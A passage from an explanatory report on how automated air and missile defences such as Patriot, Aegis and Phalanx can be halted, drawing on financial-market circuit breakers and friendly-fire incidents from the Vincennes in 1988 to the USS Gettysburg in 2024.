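The opponent must also be able to see the halt. Satellites can observe launchers leaving their positions, and receivers can detect that a radar has gone silent. A hold-fire order changes only a software setting, which an opponent cannot see and the crew can reverse in a second. The mildest halt, though often the best for correcting a mistake, is therefore often the worst for reassuring an opponent.

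### How financial markets halt trading programs

There is no publicly documented case of two automated armed forces escalating in this way. The closest well-documented example comes from financial markets, where programs respond to one another faster than people can follow.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. One seller's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini futures (contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index), worth some $1.9 billion, in 13 minutes, and other programs rapidly passed contracts back and forth. Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010) quotes regulators' findings that the E-Mini price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

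At 2:45:28 p.m., just after the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Duffy (2010) explained the mechanism to Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next stop order. The software pauses the market if such orders are about to trade beyond a set limit, which was six index points for this contract. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel most kinds of order, but the exchange completed no trades. Trading then reopened near the low, and the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

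In machinery terms, this was a category 2 stop. The market stopped moving, but the exchange kept running and traders could still respond. The stop also worked without anyone finding the cause. The selling program continued until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Duffy was executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, so he had an interest in praising the pause. But according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee also judged that the pause had worked well, though it warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

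The pause did not cover shares, and many of them kept falling. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* describes how trading firms' own systems had paused automatically in response to the price moves, which left fewer buyers. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading under a rule that other exchanges did not have. According to Duffy, the slowdown sent orders to venues with fewer buyers and made some of the falls worse. The existing market-wide halts did not trigger because the fall was just under 10% and the threshold at that time of day was 20%.

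Regulators responded with common rules. In June 2010 they approved a five-minute halt, across all US markets, in trading of any share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In March 2020, common rules halted the whole market four times, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

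If one battery is ordered to hold fire on a doubtful track and a neighbouring battery in the same force does not receive the order, the neighbour may shoot down the aircraft anyway. A halt should therefore apply to every unit that could engage the track, while leaving those units free to fire at other targets.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American broker Knight Capital had no such automatic pause on its order-routing software when it malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight routing servers. A setting that activated a new function on those seven activated an abandoned one on the eighth. The old function no longer counted how many shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending orders. While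 handling 212 customer orders, it made four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight failed at each step of halting its system. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring tool did not show the limit and could not block orders. The firm had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading, and one of their attempted repairs removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then began to malfunction in the same way.

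Disconnecting the router would have ended the losses, and the SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to do it. The threshold formula suggests that they should have done it very early. If a morning offline would have cost Knight $5 million, a 1.1% chance (5/465) of a fault on this scale would have justified disconnecting, even before staff understood the fault. The same reasoning supports halting a weapon early in a peacetime exercise, where halting does little harm, but not when the weapon is the only defence of a ship under attack.

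### Why opposing forces cannot copy the exchanges

A financial exchange can halt buyers and sellers together because they all trade through its computers. It can see their orders, apply rules they accepted in advance and cancel some mistaken trades afterwards. Opposing military forces have no shared authority with these powers. They hide their data from each other, neither can switch off the other's weapons, and nobody can undo a missile hit. Traders also generally want the market to reopen, whereas a force that is winning may not want a pause.

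Rival governments could agree in advance on what each would halt and how the other could verify it, but they would still have to enforce the agreement themselves. In early 2023, Klare found no established venue where China, Russia and the United States could discuss formal limits on hypersonic weapons. The United States had paused its strategic stability talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine.

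## How are today's high-speed defences stopped?

The U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), defines three orders for stopping fire by its own air-defence crews, only one of which applies to missiles already in the air.

- *Hold Fire* is an emergency order to stop shooting. The crew must also keep missiles in flight from reaching their targets, "if technically possible".
- *Cease Fire* stops the firing sequence against one target. The crew may go on tracking it, and missiles in flight continue.
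- *Engage Hold* prevents the computer from automatically engaging one target. Missiles in flight continue here too. The order exists only for Patriot and THAAD, two Army missile defence systems.

The Army's Hold Fire therefore covers more than the usual sense of holding fire, because it includes aborting missiles already in flight. Cease Fire and Engage Hold mostly save ammunition, by keeping two batteries from shooting at the same target or one battery from shooting at it twice. A crew that discovers it has fired at an airliner needs Hold Fire, because the other two orders would let the missile continue. The definition does not specify which missiles can be aborted, and the words "if technically possible" imply that some cannot.

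### Patriot

Patriot is a truck-mounted missile battery that the U.S. Army built to shoot down aircraft and later adapted to stop ballistic missiles. Ukraine has used it against Russia's Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that can exceed Mach 5. The crew runs a radar and up to eight launchers from one truck, the engagement control station.

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes two engagement modes. In semiautomatic mode, the operators select each target and order each engagement. In automatic mode, the computer does both while the operators mainly watch. A separate setting controls whether the computer or the crew identifies targets, so in principle a crew could identify targets and let the computer engage them.

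Before the battery can fire, someone at each launcher must turn a key from "local" to "remote", which hands control to the truck. The launcher's crew then has one minute to get at least 90 metres away. In semiautomatic mode an operator still has to order each shot, but in automatic mode the battery can fire without further human action.

Operators of a Patriot battery can override any automatic engagement decision, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*. They can also switch off the radar transmitter from their console or shut down the generators in an emergency. Both shutdowns are close to the full power-off described earlier. Turning the launcher keys back would disconnect the launchers and leave the radar running, but the launchers stand up to a kilometre from the radar, so nobody could turn the keys in time.

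Some halts happen without an operator. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-100-2* explains that a malfunction at any step of a missile's activation and arming keeps its rocket motor from igniting, which is fail-safe in the strict sense. The computer also shuts off the radar transmitter after a major failure, which stops the battery from guiding missiles but also from tracking anything.

These manuals are decades old, and the Army has since changed the software and the missiles. They show what kinds of control Patriot was built with, but current procedures are not public in the same detail.

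A battery also takes orders from a headquarters, which can control it in two ways. Under *centralized control*, the battery must ask permission for each engagement. Under *decentralized control*, the headquarters watches and steps in only when it sees a problem. These resemble the consent and the veto discussed earlier, but if a battery under centralized control loses all contact, its commander takes over and continues engaging hostile targets under the last rules received. (The Army calls this "autonomous operations", although it has nothing to do with AI.) The headquarters can therefore no longer stop the battery by withholding permission once the link fails.

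### Aegis and the Ship Self-Defense System

Aegis is the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, says its automation "minimizes operator dependency". Aegis operators write *doctrine statements*, which are rules for what the computer does automatically when a target meets certain conditions. A ship can therefore fire automatically at one kind of threat while people decide whether to fire at others.

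Several things must happen before an Aegis ship can fire. American naval groups use numbered weapon postures, and *Battle Group Operations*, a set of Navy training slides, warns that no weapon can fire in postures 1, 2 or 3 until operators move the system into a more tactical mode. Published descriptions of Aegis also mention a fire-inhibit switch with a key. Removing the key disables the weapons in hardware, even if the software has issued a command to fire.

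Once automatic fire is on, the crew can cancel the doctrine statement or take over the decisions. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the think tank CNAS, describes both Aegis and Patriot as able to revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby, but does not specify how long this takes. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), Aegis's main radar searches for targets, tracks more than 100 of them and helps guide missiles, so switching it off would be a poor way to stop one shot.

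Aircraft carriers and amphibious ships use a different program, the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines detections from several sensors into one track for each object. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, part of a Navy training manual, describes settings that range from only showing operators a "recommend engage" message to firing weapons, jamming the attacker's radar and launching decoys automatically. Switching the program back to advising is a graded halt, because it stops the automatic actions but keeps the tracks.

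### Phalanx

Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun with its own radar, which many warships carry as their last defence against missiles. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the gun searches for a target, selects it, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed it. An operator can stop an engagement with a manual override, and has control panels near the gun and in the ship's combat information centre.

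Automatic Phalanx guns rank the first six threats at about 9.1 km and open fire at about 3.6 km, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. A missile at Mach 0.9 takes about 18 seconds to travel between those two points, long enough for an alert operator to notice a mistake. At Mach 5 it takes about three seconds, and the missile hits the ship two seconds after the gun opens fire. At that speed, the figures support NAVSEA's advertising claim that guns of this type are faster than human reactions.

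Operators cannot recall bullets they have already fired. An upgraded Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, so if a surprised operator took 1.5 seconds to react, the gun would fire about 110 more rounds in that time. The gun limits this automatically by matching its burst length to the type of target. On land, where missed rounds could fall on people, the Army's version of Phalanx uses shells that destroy themselves in the air.

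The Phalanx gun also makes it harder to stop all of a ship's automatic fire. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), lists Phalanx as part of the current Aegis Combat System, but the gun can find and engage targets with its own radar. If the crew cancels an Aegis doctrine statement because an aircraft is friendly, a Phalanx in automatic mode might still fire at the aircraft when it comes close. It is unclear from public descriptions whether one control on today's ships stops both the doctrine statements and the gun.

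### Limits set before the attack

With the delays assumed earlier, a crew facing the low missile can prevent a mistaken launch only if the evidence appears within half a second of detection. A computer can check a list of conditions in milliseconds, so in practice the people who wrote the list have made most of the decision before the missile appears.

Here is an invented doctrine statement for a ship. Engage automatically if the object is

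1. within 30 km,
2. below 100 m,
3. faster than 600 metres per second,
4. heading for the ship,
5. not sending a friendly identification code, and
6. outside the corridors reserved for friendly aircraft.

The computer fires only if all six conditions hold. An airliner flying at 10,000 metres and 250 metres per second fails the second and third, so the ship will not fire at it even if its transponder has broken and it has strayed from its corridor. The real statements, including their speeds and heights, are secret.

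Each extra condition makes the system more likely to miss a real missile. If it measures each of the six correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will recognise a real missile only 89% of the time (0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89). The crew would then have a few seconds to deal by hand with about one attacker in nine. The conditions also protect the airliner less than their number suggests, because distance, height, speed and heading may all come from the same radar track, and one bad track can satisfy all four.

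Those limits would also stop the ship from firing automatically at a glider 30 km up. A second statement could drop the height limit and require a speed above 1.5 km/s, which no crewed aircraft in service can reach. A minimum speed therefore protects crewed aircraft better in a defence against hypersonic weapons than in one against ordinary cruise missiles, which fly about as fast as airliners. It does not protect friendly missiles, which can be as fast as hypersonic weapons.

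Army batteries use similar limits. Before a battle, the battalion specifies the areas where batteries may fire, the places they must protect and the criteria for identifying targets, and sends these to the batteries by data link. One method, *procedural identification*, recognises friendly aircraft by where, when, how high and in which direction they fly. A safe corridor, for example, protects a pilot whose transponder has failed, but only if the pilot stays inside it and the battery has the current map.

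Much depends on whether the rules join their conditions with "and" or "or". A U.S. Army manual gives examples of when a crew may declare an aircraft hostile, such as when it begins to attack, appears to be in an attack posture, or does not send a friendly code. The last condition alone would fit a harmless airliner with a broken transponder. Commanders write the actual criteria for each theatre of war. Under the manual, crews generally consider ballistic missiles hostile from their trajectory alone because it is so distinctive.

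Commanders can also set the standing orders described earlier (weapons free, tight and hold) separately for different weapons, volumes of airspace and types of aircraft. A battery could be on weapons free for ballistic missiles and on weapons hold for everything that flies like an aeroplane. But even weapons hold permits self-defence, so none of these orders is a complete off switch.

The shortest engagements depend almost entirely on such rules. When the Army's guns defend against rockets and mortar shells, there is no time for permission to pass down the chain of command, so the manual leaves those decisions to the lowest level that the rules allow. Israel's Iron Dome, which also defends against rockets, filters targets by likely harm. Its software predicts where each rocket will land, and the battery normally does not fire at those heading for open ground. Israel has published much less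 about how a crew stops Iron Dome than the US Army has about Patriot.

Limits set in advance become weaker as they cover more space and time. CNAS describes LOCAAS, a small American missile designed to look for hidden missile launchers and attack only objects that matched its library of targets. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, or more if it had used less fuel on the way. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials feared that the risk of hitting the wrong thing would grow with the area and duration of the search. A data link could have let people intervene, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something new to attack.

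### Stopping an interceptor in flight

A guided missile can be stopped after launch in three main ways. The crew can send it a command to destroy itself or turn away, the ship or battery can stop helping it find the target, or the missile can destroy itself automatically. Which method works depends on where the missile gets its guidance.

The older Patriot missiles depend on a radar and computer on the ground until the intercept. The radar first steers the missile towards the target, then illuminates the target with a special signal. The missile picks up the reflection and relays it to the radar, and the computer works out the corrections and sends them up. If the operators switched the radar off, the missile would lose both the reflection and its instructions.

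Withdrawing guidance would not necessarily make the interceptor miss an airliner, because it may already be on course to meet the airliner and hold that course. An airliner in a gentle turn with a sideways acceleration a of 2 m/s² moves ½at² off the predicted path in t seconds, which is 1 metre after one second and 25 metres after five. Even at 25 metres, the warhead's fragments might still reach it. An airliner flying perfectly straight does not move off the path at all. Withdrawing guidance works best against a target that swerves, and an airliner's pilots have no reason to swerve if they do not know about the missile.

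An order to turn away is much more effective. An interceptor that turns at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, moves 50 metres off course in one second and 200 metres in two. An order to self-destruct also works if it arrives early enough for the fragments to scatter before they reach the aircraft. Either order requires a working link and a missile built to obey it. The older Patriot missile's fuse arms only near the end of the flight, so in principle an earlier order could leave the warhead inert, though the missile might still hit the aircraft. The manuals do not establish that Patriot crews can send such an order.

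Self-guided missiles are harder to stop. Most versions of the Navy's SM-2 follow the reflection of a radar beam that the ship points at the target, so the ship can cut off their guidance by withdrawing that beam, without shutting down its main radar. The newer SM-6, which the Navy relies on against hypersonic weapons near the end of their flight, carries its own radar, and Patriot's newer PAC-3 has its own seeker. The Rolling Airframe Missile, which the Ship Self-Defense System can fire, homes on the target's radio signals and heat and needs no help from the ship after launch.

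Withholding guidance can stop an SM-6 or a PAC-3 only before its seeker has found the target. In the earlier example, evidence of a mistake had to appear within 3.5 seconds of launch for a person to abort the interceptor. If the seeker takes over for the last three seconds and the crew cannot order the missile to destroy itself, the evidence must appear within half a second. Disarming the fuse would not help much with a PAC-3, because the missile destroys its target mainly by hitting it.

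Some missiles can find a target after losing contact with the ground. One Patriot version, designed to attack aircraft that jam radars, seeks out the strongest emitter and can fly without its link for three times as long as the standard missile. That makes it harder to defeat by jamming, but it also means a crew could not count on stopping it by switching off the radar. The standard missile can presumably also fly for some time without the link.

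Many interceptors destroy themselves after a set time or after missing their target, even if they guide themselves and have lost their data link. This protects people on the ground and limits the damage from a false track when there is no real object to hit. It doesn't protect an airliner mistaken for a target if the interceptor hits it before self-destructing.

In the table below, "unconfirmed" means that the public descriptions do not establish whether the halt exists.

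| System | Halt before launch | Halt after launch | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Cancel the doctrine statement, return to human control or use the fire-inhibit key | SM-2: withdraw the illuminating beam. SM-6: withhold updates before the seeker finds the target. Destruct order unconfirmed | CNAS and *Battle Group Operations* for controls before launch; halts after launch inferred from guidance |
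| Ship Self-Defense System | Switch from automatic fire to advice | Rolling Airframe Missile: no halt by withdrawing guidance; destruct order unconfirmed | *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* for modes |
| Phalanx | Manual mode or manual override | None for rounds already fired; land version's shells self-destruct | NavWeaps for automatic fire |
| Patriot, older missiles | Override, semiautomatic mode or Engage Hold | Switch off the radar, with uncertain effect; destruct order unconfirmed | U.S. Army, 1987, and U.S. Army, 2020 |
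| Patriot, PAC-3 | Override, semiautomatic mode or Engage Hold | Withhold updates before the seeker finds the target; destruct order unconfirmed | U.S. Army for the seeker; halt after launch inferred |
| THAAD | Engage Hold | Unaffected by Engage Hold; response to Hold Fire unconfirmed | U.S. Army, 2020 |

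## What happened when a defence fired at the wrong target?

In most of the well-documented accidents, the crew could have held fire, and somebody nearby had information that should have made them do so. Official investigations are therefore more useful for understanding why people fail to halt a defence than how switches break. None of the defences below is known to have used machine learning, and none faced a hypersonic missile, but several mistook a slow aircraft for a fast weapon.

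### A British Tornado, March 2003

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On the night of 22–23 March, a battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait detected an object descending towards it that was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base with Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams aboard.

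The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot crews see these classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, so this crew saw a missile symbol. The battery also sent the coded radio challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF) and got no valid reply. The Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

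The crew could have held fire and waited. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry concluded in 2004 that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting looks dangerous to people who believe a missile is coming at them, and the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The board also criticised the classification rules, which were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world and so also matched an aircraft descending to land. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

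US Central Command, which ran the war, said a faulty transponder on the Tornado was to blame. It found that the crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Even the strictest standing order, weapons hold, has an exception for self-defence, and here a wrong icon triggered it.

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, questioned the rules themselves in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. He argued that the coalition controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it was American or British. The same reasoning applies to anti-radiation missiles, because aircraft usually launch them. If the enemy has no aircraft flying, the probability that such a track is harmless is close to 1 before anyone looks at the radar.

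### A US Navy F/A-18, April 2003

Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had reported a ballistic missile.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby, so the radar could keep tracking but the launchers could not fire. When the false track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so the computer fired once they were ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors hit the jet. Interference between radars had probably created the false track.

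The standby order worked as a hold-fire order until someone lifted it. The officer may have meant only to prepare for a shot, but in automatic mode, preparing the system to fire also made it fire. The machinery standard described earlier forbids this arrangement, because resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to abort the interceptors. They were reportedly PAC-3s, which are hard to stop after launch.

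The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns and a third incident, in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery it had mistaken for an enemy one. The board identified three main weaknesses.

- The IFF system performed "very poorly". It had already done so in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair.
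- Patriot, Aegis and the airborne radar aircraft did not reliably share and match their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own headquarters.
- Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

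With those numbers, even very accurate software is dangerous if operators trust every alarm. Suppose it mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so about 30% of its alarms would be false (4.1/13.1).

The Board recommended repairing IFF, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control through new software, displays and training. But it judged the missile defence a substantial success. The batteries had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed intercepts and one probable. The Board's public summary contains no estimate of how many of those missiles a more closely supervised Patriot would have missed.

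### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of 21–22 December 2024 it fired two SM-2 missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18s, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. All four aviators survived.

The Gettysburg was badly prepared for that night. It had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning the evening's air strikes on the Houthis, the armed group in Yemen that was attacking ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Link 16, the network aircraft and ships use to share their positions, was down for about three hours after the strikes began. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner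 than the crew expected, and commanders told some of the strike aircraft to defend against them as well.

Several things went wrong as the aircraft flew home. The people in the cruiser's combat information centre were changing shifts. A helicopter was landing on the ship, so the crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar. The IFF system was malfunctioning, and the new shift did not know it. A radar plane that might have helped had a radar fault. Some of the crew believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

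Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the firing from the Navy's 152-page investigation. The cruiser launched both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 UTC. The first jet's crew saw a missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and the pilot heard it explode after his parachute had opened. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." At about the same time, the carrier group's lawyer noticed that what others had called a cruise missile had the markings of friendly aircraft.

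The group's *battle watch captain*, the officer supervising the fight for the admiral, could have overruled the cruiser. The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire. But for almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. Some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored or did not hear them, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

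An order to stop could probably have saved only the second jet, because the alarm about the first came too late. According to The War Zone, the second crew watched the first jet explode and then saw another missile leave the cruiser. So for perhaps a minute or less, there was evidence of a mistake while the second missile was still in its launcher. An ordinary hold-fire order would have worked then, without an in-flight abort.

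Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators concluded the admiral should have stopped the second shot. They also found that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The group used command by veto, so a shot could go ahead unless a superior objected.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues speaking up firmly enough to stop a mistake. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives possible examples in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. One operator on the Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing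 a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not persistently enough to get through. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its findings, so these details are less certain than the official ones.

Eyer also describes an automatic halt. The cruiser's missile system challenges a target before each shot and cannot fire if the right coded reply comes back. This check needs no human decision, but it is not fail-safe. If faulty equipment loses a friendly jet's reply, the system receives nothing, just as it would from an enemy missile. A fail-safe version would block automatic fire whenever the ship's own IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment was faulty. But an enemy who could imitate such a fault by jamming could then stop the ship from firing automatically.

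After the shootdown, the Navy found that the IFF software problem also affected other ships. It spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". He left the ship in January 2025, although The Washington Times (2025) notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not published the penalties it imposed. A senior official said they could range from revoking a watch-standing qualification to proceedings under military law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

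### Did someone abort the second missile?

The second SM-2 passed about 100 feet (30 metres) behind the jet. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers that distance in about an eighth of a second. If the Gettysburg's crew caused the miss by aborting the missile in flight, the incident would be a rare public example of an abort saving a friendly aircraft.

The missile's guidance may have been shut off in flight. The Washington Times wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact", but didn't explain how. The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* reported that, soon after the incident, the Navy was examining whether the guidance had been shut off. Doing so was possible in principle, because most SM-2s depend on the ship's illuminating beam.

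The aviators' evidence fits an ordinary miss better. Their pilot switched on the afterburners to outrun the missile and saw its motor burn out before it passed behind them. A missile without thrust loses speed, especially if it has to climb or turn, while a jet on afterburner gains it. The crew then watched the missile explode in the water. None of the published accounts of the investigation describes anyone ordering an abort, and the battle watch captain certainly did not order one in time. The jet therefore most likely escaped by speeding up. Its pilot could do that only because he had seen the missile, which an airliner's pilots might not have noticed.

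### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es while Iranian drones, missiles and aircraft were attacking. Central Command attributed the losses to a mistake by Kuwait's air defences. All six crew members ejected safely. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data also list the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

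A single Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 misidentified the three jets and fired a missile at each, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*. Central Command declined to comment on that account. Analysts cited in SlashGear's *This American Fighter Jet Has Never Lost An In-Air Battle* thought the limited damage visible in videos fitted small air-to-air missiles better than large ground-launched ones. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also attributes the loss to Kuwaiti friendly fire.

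A pilot can hold fire before each shot, and a ground controller can order the pilot to stop. It is not publicly known whether anyone gave such an order, how much time passed between the three shots or what Kuwait has changed since. If the Journal's sources are right, a person chose to fire all three missiles, so requiring a human decision would not necessarily prevent the mistakes of an automatic defence.

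A later case from the region is unconfirmed. An American F-16 crashed into the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026, and Central Command was investigating whether friendly fire had brought it down, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026).

### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, reported a descending F-14 fighter.

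The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He could have refused permission, and he did delay while the crew radioed warnings that went unanswered. But he relied on what his crew told him, and the large displays in front of him did not show the aircraft's altitude. The Navy's investigators recommended adding it to the displays.

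A runtime monitor that compared the crew's claims with the radar data might have caught this error. The same monitor would not have helped on the Gettysburg if it used the same faulty identification data as the crew.

### Accidents during exercises

Stopping costs almost nothing in an exercise, but two accidents show why people can still fail to do it in time.

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung out of its firing sector during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. It killed nine soldiers and injured more than a dozen. Journalists initially suspected the gun's computer, but the official inquiry reportedly blamed a mechanical failure involving a broken pin.

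A gun of this type fires about 18 rounds a second from its two barrels. Accounts of the accident differ on whether the gun fired one short burst of perhaps 20 rounds or emptied its magazines, which would have taken nearly half a minute. A short burst would have ended in about a second, before a surprised person could have reached any switch. In that case, only a safeguard already in place would have helped, such as a metal block that keeps the gun from turning too far or a rule that nobody stands where it could point. Little public detail is available about what the army changed afterwards.

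The other accident began with confusion about whether an exercise was taking place. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes a night on a ship in the Mediterranean when a supervisor woke two sailors and told them to man their stations. They slept in the missile mount because the ship was short of beds. One thought at first that it was an exercise, but they had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night. An officer then phoned again to hurry them.

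The details match an accident on 1 October 1992, when the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga fired two missiles at the Turkish destroyer Muavenet and killed five people. The officers had intended a simulated attack, but the missile crew prepared a real one. The crew could have kept the missiles switched to safe with no downside, though they had no reason to if they believed the attack was real.

### Time, knowledge and authority

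| Case | Time to stop the shot | Halt available | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About 60 seconds | Wait before firing | Knowledge: no IFF reply and overly broad classification |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not public | Launchers on standby, until an officer lifted it | Interface: making the launchers ready also fired them |
| Gettysburg, first jet | Not public | Hold fire | Knowledge: faulty IFF that the crew trusted |
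| Gettysburg, second jet | Perhaps a minute or less | Hold fire | Authority: the people who could overrule the ship did not |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | Pilot or controller stops the attack | Knowledge; the cause is not public |
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Captain refuses permission | Knowledge and interface: the crew misreported correct data |
| South African gun, 2007 | About a second, if it was a short burst | None that a person could reach in time | Mechanism |

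The categories overlap. The Gettysburg's crew lacked knowledge partly because their displays did not warn them that IFF had failed, which is an interface problem. Still, among the cases with a known or estimated time, only the South African gun may have acted too fast for a person to intervene.

The ship in the earlier example has only 13 seconds between detecting the low missile and intercepting it, so these incidents do not show that people could supervise a defence against hypersonic missiles. The Tornado's crew died after a decision that took up to a minute, and the battle watch captain stayed silent for more than 20 times as long as that whole engagement. More speed would make these failures worse. The repairs that would help most in 13 seconds are those made beforehand, such as narrower classification rules, tested IFF equipment and a launcher control that separates readiness from firing.

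### Halts that worked

A list of accidents overstates how often halts fail, because armed forces have little reason to announce that a crew almost fired and then stopped. On the same night in 2024, the Gettysburg treated a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it. The public learned of this only because investigators were looking into the other two cases.

The size of the distortion is unknown because very different success rates for halts could produce the same published accidents. If five shootdowns came from ten mistaken engagements that reached the point where someone could still stop them, halts worked half the time. If the five came from 100 such engagements, halts worked 95% of the time.

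A list of mistaken shots also leaves out cases where a defence wrongly held fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was not in automatic mode and never fired. The crew of the Vincennes, which was patrolling the same gulf 14 months later, knew what had happened to the Stark.

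## Can the people in charge reach and use the switch?

Those accidents suggest that a halt control helps only if a person who notices a mistake can reach it, is allowed to use it and is willing to overrule the computer. Armed forces publish a fair amount about the halt functions on their consoles but very little about how they guard, wire or power the switches, so the engineering described here comes mainly from industrial machines. The evidence on judgement comes largely from experiments with students and members of the public, and from a psychologist who has studied Patriot crews for decades.

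### Guards, wiring and power

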